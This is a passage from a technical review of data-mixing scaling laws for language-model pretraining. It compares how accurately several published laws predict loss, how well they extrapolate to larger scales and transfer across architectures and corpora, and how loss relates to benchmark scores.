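| Exponential law | 323 | 7.0% | 0.059 |

RegMix has no entry for constants because Dai and Zheng fitted it as an ensemble of 100 decision trees, for which a few dozen models provide little training data. The additive law has 35 constants for each target domain, fitted to fewer than 64 observations. It could easily have overfit, but it beat BiMix, which has two constants per domain.

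The table may have the absolute errors of the exponential law and BiMix swapped. As printed, the exponential law ranks last by relative error but fourth by absolute error, while BiMix ranks fourth by relative error and last by absolute error. Dividing a law's absolute error by its relative error gives roughly the loss on the domains where the law makes its mistakes. This is between 2.1 and 2.5 nats for the other four rows, as expected for text, but 0.8 for the exponential law and 4.9 for BiMix, which is very high for a billion-parameter model. Swapping the two absolute errors changes these figures to 2.1 and 2.0, and both measures then give the same ranking. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, but a swap is a simpler explanation than two laws failing on opposite kinds of text.

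At these losses, an error of 1.5% is about 0.034 nats. That is not far above the spread of 0.027 nats that Bryant and Liu measured between repeated runs of other models, so a better formula may not reduce it much. However, Khandelwal and colleagues trained their smallest and largest models with three random seeds each, and the loss varied by less than 0.3%. If the noise in the 64 models is that low, most of the 1.5% error comes from the law itself.

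Dai and Zheng tested their own law, and some of their choices may have helped it. They fitted their law and the additive law with a global search, but fitted the exponential law and BiMix with a standard curve-fitting routine started from several random points. For laws that predict infinite loss when a domain has zero weight, including their own, they dropped the observations where a domain was missing from the mixture. If they did the same for the test models, those laws were not tested on some of the hardest cases.

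The same doubt applies to the other comparisons, in which each team found its own law more accurate than the alternatives it tested. Shukor and colleagues found their additive law more accurate than BiMix and the exponential law. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* reports that its law, CAMEL, is more accurate than the exponential law and the laws of Shukor and colleagues. Chen and colleagues count the lack of standard evaluations among the main problems in research on data mixing.

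Ma and Narayanan cite a 2025 comparison in which no data-mixing method consistently beat equal shares. The comparison attributed this to the lack of terms for interactions between domains. It probably came too early to cover the additive law, which has a constant for every pair of training and target domains. The mixtures from Dai and Zheng's law reached a lower loss than equal shares in all four of their settings.

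### Larger models

Dai and Zheng also tested whether their law can choose a mixture for a larger model. In one test, on four domains, they fitted it to models with 200 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens, and chose a mixture for a model with 700 million parameters trained on 16 billion tokens. In the other, on the seven domains of SlimPajama, they fitted it at 122 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, and chose a mixture for 1 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens. The larger runs took 7 times as much compute as the smaller ones in the first test and 25 times as much in the second.

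The law was fitted at a single model size and a single number of tokens, although it has exponents for both. This is possible because the data penalty depends on the number of tokens from each domain. Raising a domain's share from 10% to 40% has the same effect on that penalty as quadrupling the whole dataset at a fixed share. Changing the mixture weights also moves model capacity between domains, which gives the fit some information about the effect of increasing capacity. Varying the mixture can therefore substitute for varying the scale, provided the theory behind the law is right.

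In the four-domain test, the mixture calculated for the larger scale gave a lower loss than both the mixture calculated for the small scale and the one chosen by the additive law. In the seven-domain test, it again beat the small-scale mixture and tied with the additive law's, even though Shukor and colleagues had fitted the additive law to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, including runs at the target scale.

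These experiments test whether the chosen mixture is good, but not whether the predicted loss is accurate. The loss changes slowly near the best mixture, so a law with the wrong exponents could still lead to a good choice. Comparing predicted and measured losses at 700 million parameters would be a stricter test of exponents estimated at one small scale.

The CAMEL team did compare losses at a larger scale, fitting models of six sizes and predicting the losses of a seventh, roughly 1.7 times as large as the largest in the fit. CAMEL had the lowest error of the methods compared, whether the fit used 18 runs or 66. For its 55-billion-parameter model, about eight times as large as any in the fit, the team compared only benchmark scores.

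Khandelwal and colleagues predicted the losses of a 12.6-billion-parameter model to within 2.6%. However, training that model took only about twice the compute of the largest run in their fit, if compute is calculated from the parameters active for each token.

The table compares the largest of these tests, with compute estimated as 6ND. For mixture-of-experts models, N is the number of active parameters.

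| Test | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | What the test checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | 7 billion | 150 billion | 6 × 10^21 | Choice of mixture |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 12.6 billion (3.8 billion active) | 200 billion | 5 × 10^21 | Predicted loss |
| Dai and Zheng | 1 billion | 30 billion | 2 × 10^20 | Choice of mixture |
| CAMEL | 55 billion (1.2 billion active) | 20 billion in the stage with varied mixtures | 1 × 10^20 | Choice of mixture |

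Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. This took roughly 4 × 10^25 operations, about 6,000 times as many as the largest run in the table. The leading runs of 2026 are presumably larger still, but developers rarely publish their size.

Khandelwal and colleagues leave models with far more than 10 billion active parameters, and runs of more than a trillion tokens, to future work. Their worked example, a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need nearly 600 times the compute of their largest test. Even laws for a single fixed mixture are unreliable when extrapolated that far. Mlodozeniec and Frei compared equally good fits that already disagreed widely at half that distance.

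### Other architectures

The broadest evidence on architecture comes from *LLMs on the Line*, in which Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied more than 6,000 checkpoints. They trained Llama models, which are standard transformers, and Mamba models, which do not use attention. The models had between 59 and 420 million parameters, and each was trained on FineWeb-Edu, C4 or a copyright-free version of the Pile. They also studied published models with up to 20 billion parameters.

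For each checkpoint they measured the loss on two datasets and plotted one against the other. The points from one training setup fell on a curve of the kind Brandfonbrener and colleagues had fitted, in which one excess loss is proportional to the other raised to a power κ. Here both losses come from the same model, whereas Brandfonbrener and colleagues had paired different models trained on different corpora.

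The team then changed one part of the setup at a time and measured the area between the old and new curves. They expressed losses in bits per byte of text, which makes models with different tokenizers comparable, and measured the area over a range of 2 bits. Changing the training corpus gave an area of 0.22. Changing the architecture, model size, optimizer settings or context length gave 0.02, and changing the tokenizer gave 0.01.

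Averaged over the range, changing the corpus moved the curve by 0.11 bits per byte, or about 0.3 nats per token at four bytes per token. Switching from Llama to Mamba moved it by 0.03 nats per token, which is about a tenth as much and close to the noise between repeated runs.

The curves don't show that scaling exponents are independent of the architecture, because N and D have dropped out of them. Suppose the excess loss falls as D^−0.40 on one dataset and as D^−0.44 on another, so that κ, the ratio of the exponents, is 1.1. A different architecture with exponents of 0.60 and 0.66 would have the same κ and follow the same curve, but doubling the data would remove 34% of its excess loss on the first dataset instead of 24%.

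This result is evidence that relative exponents stay the same when the architecture changes, though the exponents themselves may change. It is consistent with the jump in α that Shukor, Fini and colleagues saw with mixtures of experts, and with the effect of learning rates in *(Mis)Fitting*, because both could occur without changing the curves that relate one loss to another.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested no mixture-of-experts models, which many developers of multimodal models now use. This weakens their argument that GPT, Llama and Mamba cover the dominant designs and that other architectures are therefore unlikely to behave differently. Their comparison of optimizers was narrower than planned because most models trained with one of the two did not converge. One group of published models also lay well off the other curves, for reasons the team could not confirm.

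These curves have limited practical use for someone with a mixing law. A developer who changes the architecture but keeps the mixture could measure the new model's loss on one domain and read its approximate losses on the others from the old curves. But changing the mixture changes the training data, which shifts the curves.

Nobody seems to have fitted a mixing law on one architecture and used it to predict losses on another. CAMEL uses one design at every size, and Khandelwal and colleagues widened one design without changing the number of layers or experts. Chen and colleagues note that developers who choose a mixture by training a small stand-in model must repeat the whole procedure if the main model's architecture changes.

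### Other corpora

There seems to be no published test in which constants fitted on one corpus predicted the loss on another without refitting. Several formulas have worked on more than one corpus after refitting. Ge and colleagues fitted BiMix to the Pile and SlimPajama, Dai and Zheng fitted their law to the same two corpora, and Shukor and colleagues fitted the additive law to text, multimodal documents and captioned images. These results support the claim that one formula can describe many mixtures, but they don't show whether one set of constants can.

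The constants in most mixing laws are specific to named pairs of domains, so they don't apply to a corpus that divides its text differently. Even when domains have the same name, small differences in how the text was prepared may matter. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the Pile fell on a slightly different curve from models trained on a version with duplicate documents removed.

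Sedova and colleagues came closest to a transfer between corpora. They fitted their law to German and English, then in one run successfully reused its repetition counts for Wikipedia and scientific papers.

The experiment transfers a recommended setting rather than a predicted loss, and the setting did not have to be precise. Sedova and colleagues found that a wide range of repetitions, especially for small sources, gave a loss no worse than that of the best run with 10% less compute. A law with rather poor constants could therefore have passed the test.

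A developer who can do a few new training runs has better prospects, since Brandfonbrener and colleagues needed only a handful to translate a scaling law from one corpus to another. However, they tested this on whole corpora, not on a law that takes mixture weights as input.

Most of the runs needed to test directly whether a mixing law holds across corpora may already exist. The Pile and SlimPajama both contain Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, GitHub code and arXiv papers, and losses are available for many mixtures of each corpus, on models of about a billion parameters. Someone could fit a law to the losses from one corpus and use it to predict the losses on the shared domains in the other. Accurate predictions would be evidence that the law transfers, but inaccurate ones would be hard to interpret because the two sets of runs also differ in their training setups.

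Khandelwal and colleagues present their work as a method for fitting laws to a particular context. They expect the constants to depend on the tokenizers, the quality of the data and the details of the architecture, but expect the ordering of mixtures to be more robust.

A fitted law can sometimes be reused even if its constants don't transfer. Because it predicts the loss on each domain separately, a developer can change how much each domain matters and calculate a new mixture for the same corpus without training more models. Chen and colleagues consider this the main advantage of fitted laws over methods that optimise a mixture for one goal on one small model.

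### Choosing between corpora with small runs

A developer who wants to know only which of two datasets is better can ignore the exponents if the ranking at small scale holds at large scale. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often it does by training 1,050 models on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. The team planned to train every model on 100 tokens per parameter, but stopped the second and third runs early at all sizes except the largest. Most of the corpora were web text that differed in sources, filtering and deduplication.

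The team scored the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, ranked the 25 corpora at each model size, and counted how many of the 300 pairs of corpora were in the same order as at 1 billion parameters. At 150 million parameters, about 80% of the pairs were in the same order, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and about 60 pairs were reversed. The 150-million-parameter model needs about 2% of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter model because it has fewer parameters and trains on proportionally fewer tokens.

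The team also tried eight versions of a scaling-law forecast. For each corpus, they fitted a power law with a floor to the losses at three or more model sizes, extrapolated it to 1 billion parameters, and converted the result to an accuracy. For a given amount of compute, none of the eight was better for choosing a corpus than simply ranking the corpora at one model size.

This is a poor result for scaling laws, which should in principle do better because they can predict that curves will cross. A likely reason is that errors in the fitted floors and exponents differ between corpora, while a ranking at one size requires no fit. The eight forecasts used a separate law for each corpus and no mixture weights. A mixing law fits a common set of constants to all the runs, which might make its forecasts less noisy, but the study did not include one.

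It is unclear how many of the 60 wrong pairs are real crossings. Magnusson and colleagues often saw curves cross but found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. For some corpora, the accuracy of billion-parameter runs that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most benchmarks, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two similar corpora.

The result also complicates a common argument for scale-aware mixing laws. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* cites the study as evidence that mixtures chosen on small models may not suit large ones. The study did find this for a fifth of the pairs, but none of the alternatives it tested did better.

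### From loss to benchmark scores

A mixture that lowers the loss on general text may not improve performance on tasks. The table shows the clearest example, from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which compares three Llama models with 417 million parameters after training on about 8 billion tokens. The first column of numbers is the average loss on five general corpora, and the second is the average loss on the correct answers to five benchmarks.

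| Training corpus | General text | Benchmark answers |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile, copyright-free version | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same loss on general text but differ by 0.74 nats on the benchmarks. The model trained on the Pile has the lowest loss on general text but does much worse than the FineWeb-Edu model on the benchmarks. A mixing law that perfectly predicted loss on general text would lead a developer to choose the Pile. A developer who cares about tasks needs a mixing law for a target that resembles those tasks, such as the one Shukor and colleagues made for OpenHermes.

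CAMEL avoided the problem by predicting benchmark scores from losses on many validation sets. It calculated mixtures for its balanced target and for three others that gave more weight to mathematics, code or knowledge benchmarks. The table gives the weighted average score, in percent, of the 55-billion-parameter models trained on each method's mixture. The last column is for a mixture optimised on a small model and used unchanged at 55 billion parameters.

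| Target | CAMEL | Laws of Shukor and colleagues | Exponential law | Small-model mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 53.2 | 52.6 | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| Mathematics | 49.7 | 49.4 | 47.9 | 44.8 |
| Code | 52.8 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| Knowledge | 56.5 | 55.9 | 55.0 | 55.1 |

CAMEL's lead over the laws of Shukor and colleagues is between 0.3 and 0.8 points. Repeated runs in the study by Magnusson and colleagues differed enough that any one of these gaps could be noise, although CAMEL was ahead for all four targets. Its lead over the small-model mixture is larger, reaching 5 points for mathematics. CAMEL's mixture also had the highest average on seven further benchmarks that were not used to choose the mixtures.

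The best measure of performance depends on the size of the small models. Magnusson and colleagues compared accuracy with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, which is closely related to its loss. At small scale, this probability was at least as good as accuracy at predicting which corpus would lead to higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters. On several benchmarks it predicted the right corpus more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the compute, using models of about 10 million parameters. On two programming benchmarks, small-scale accuracy was almost useless because the problems were too hard, but the probability predicted the better corpus in about 80% of pairs.

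The probability's advantage over accuracy disappeared as the small models approached the size of the target. Over the last tenfold increase in compute, accuracy became the better predictor, and the probability sometimes became less reliable. On two mathematics benchmarks, neither measure in small models predicted accuracy at 1 billion parameters much better than chance.
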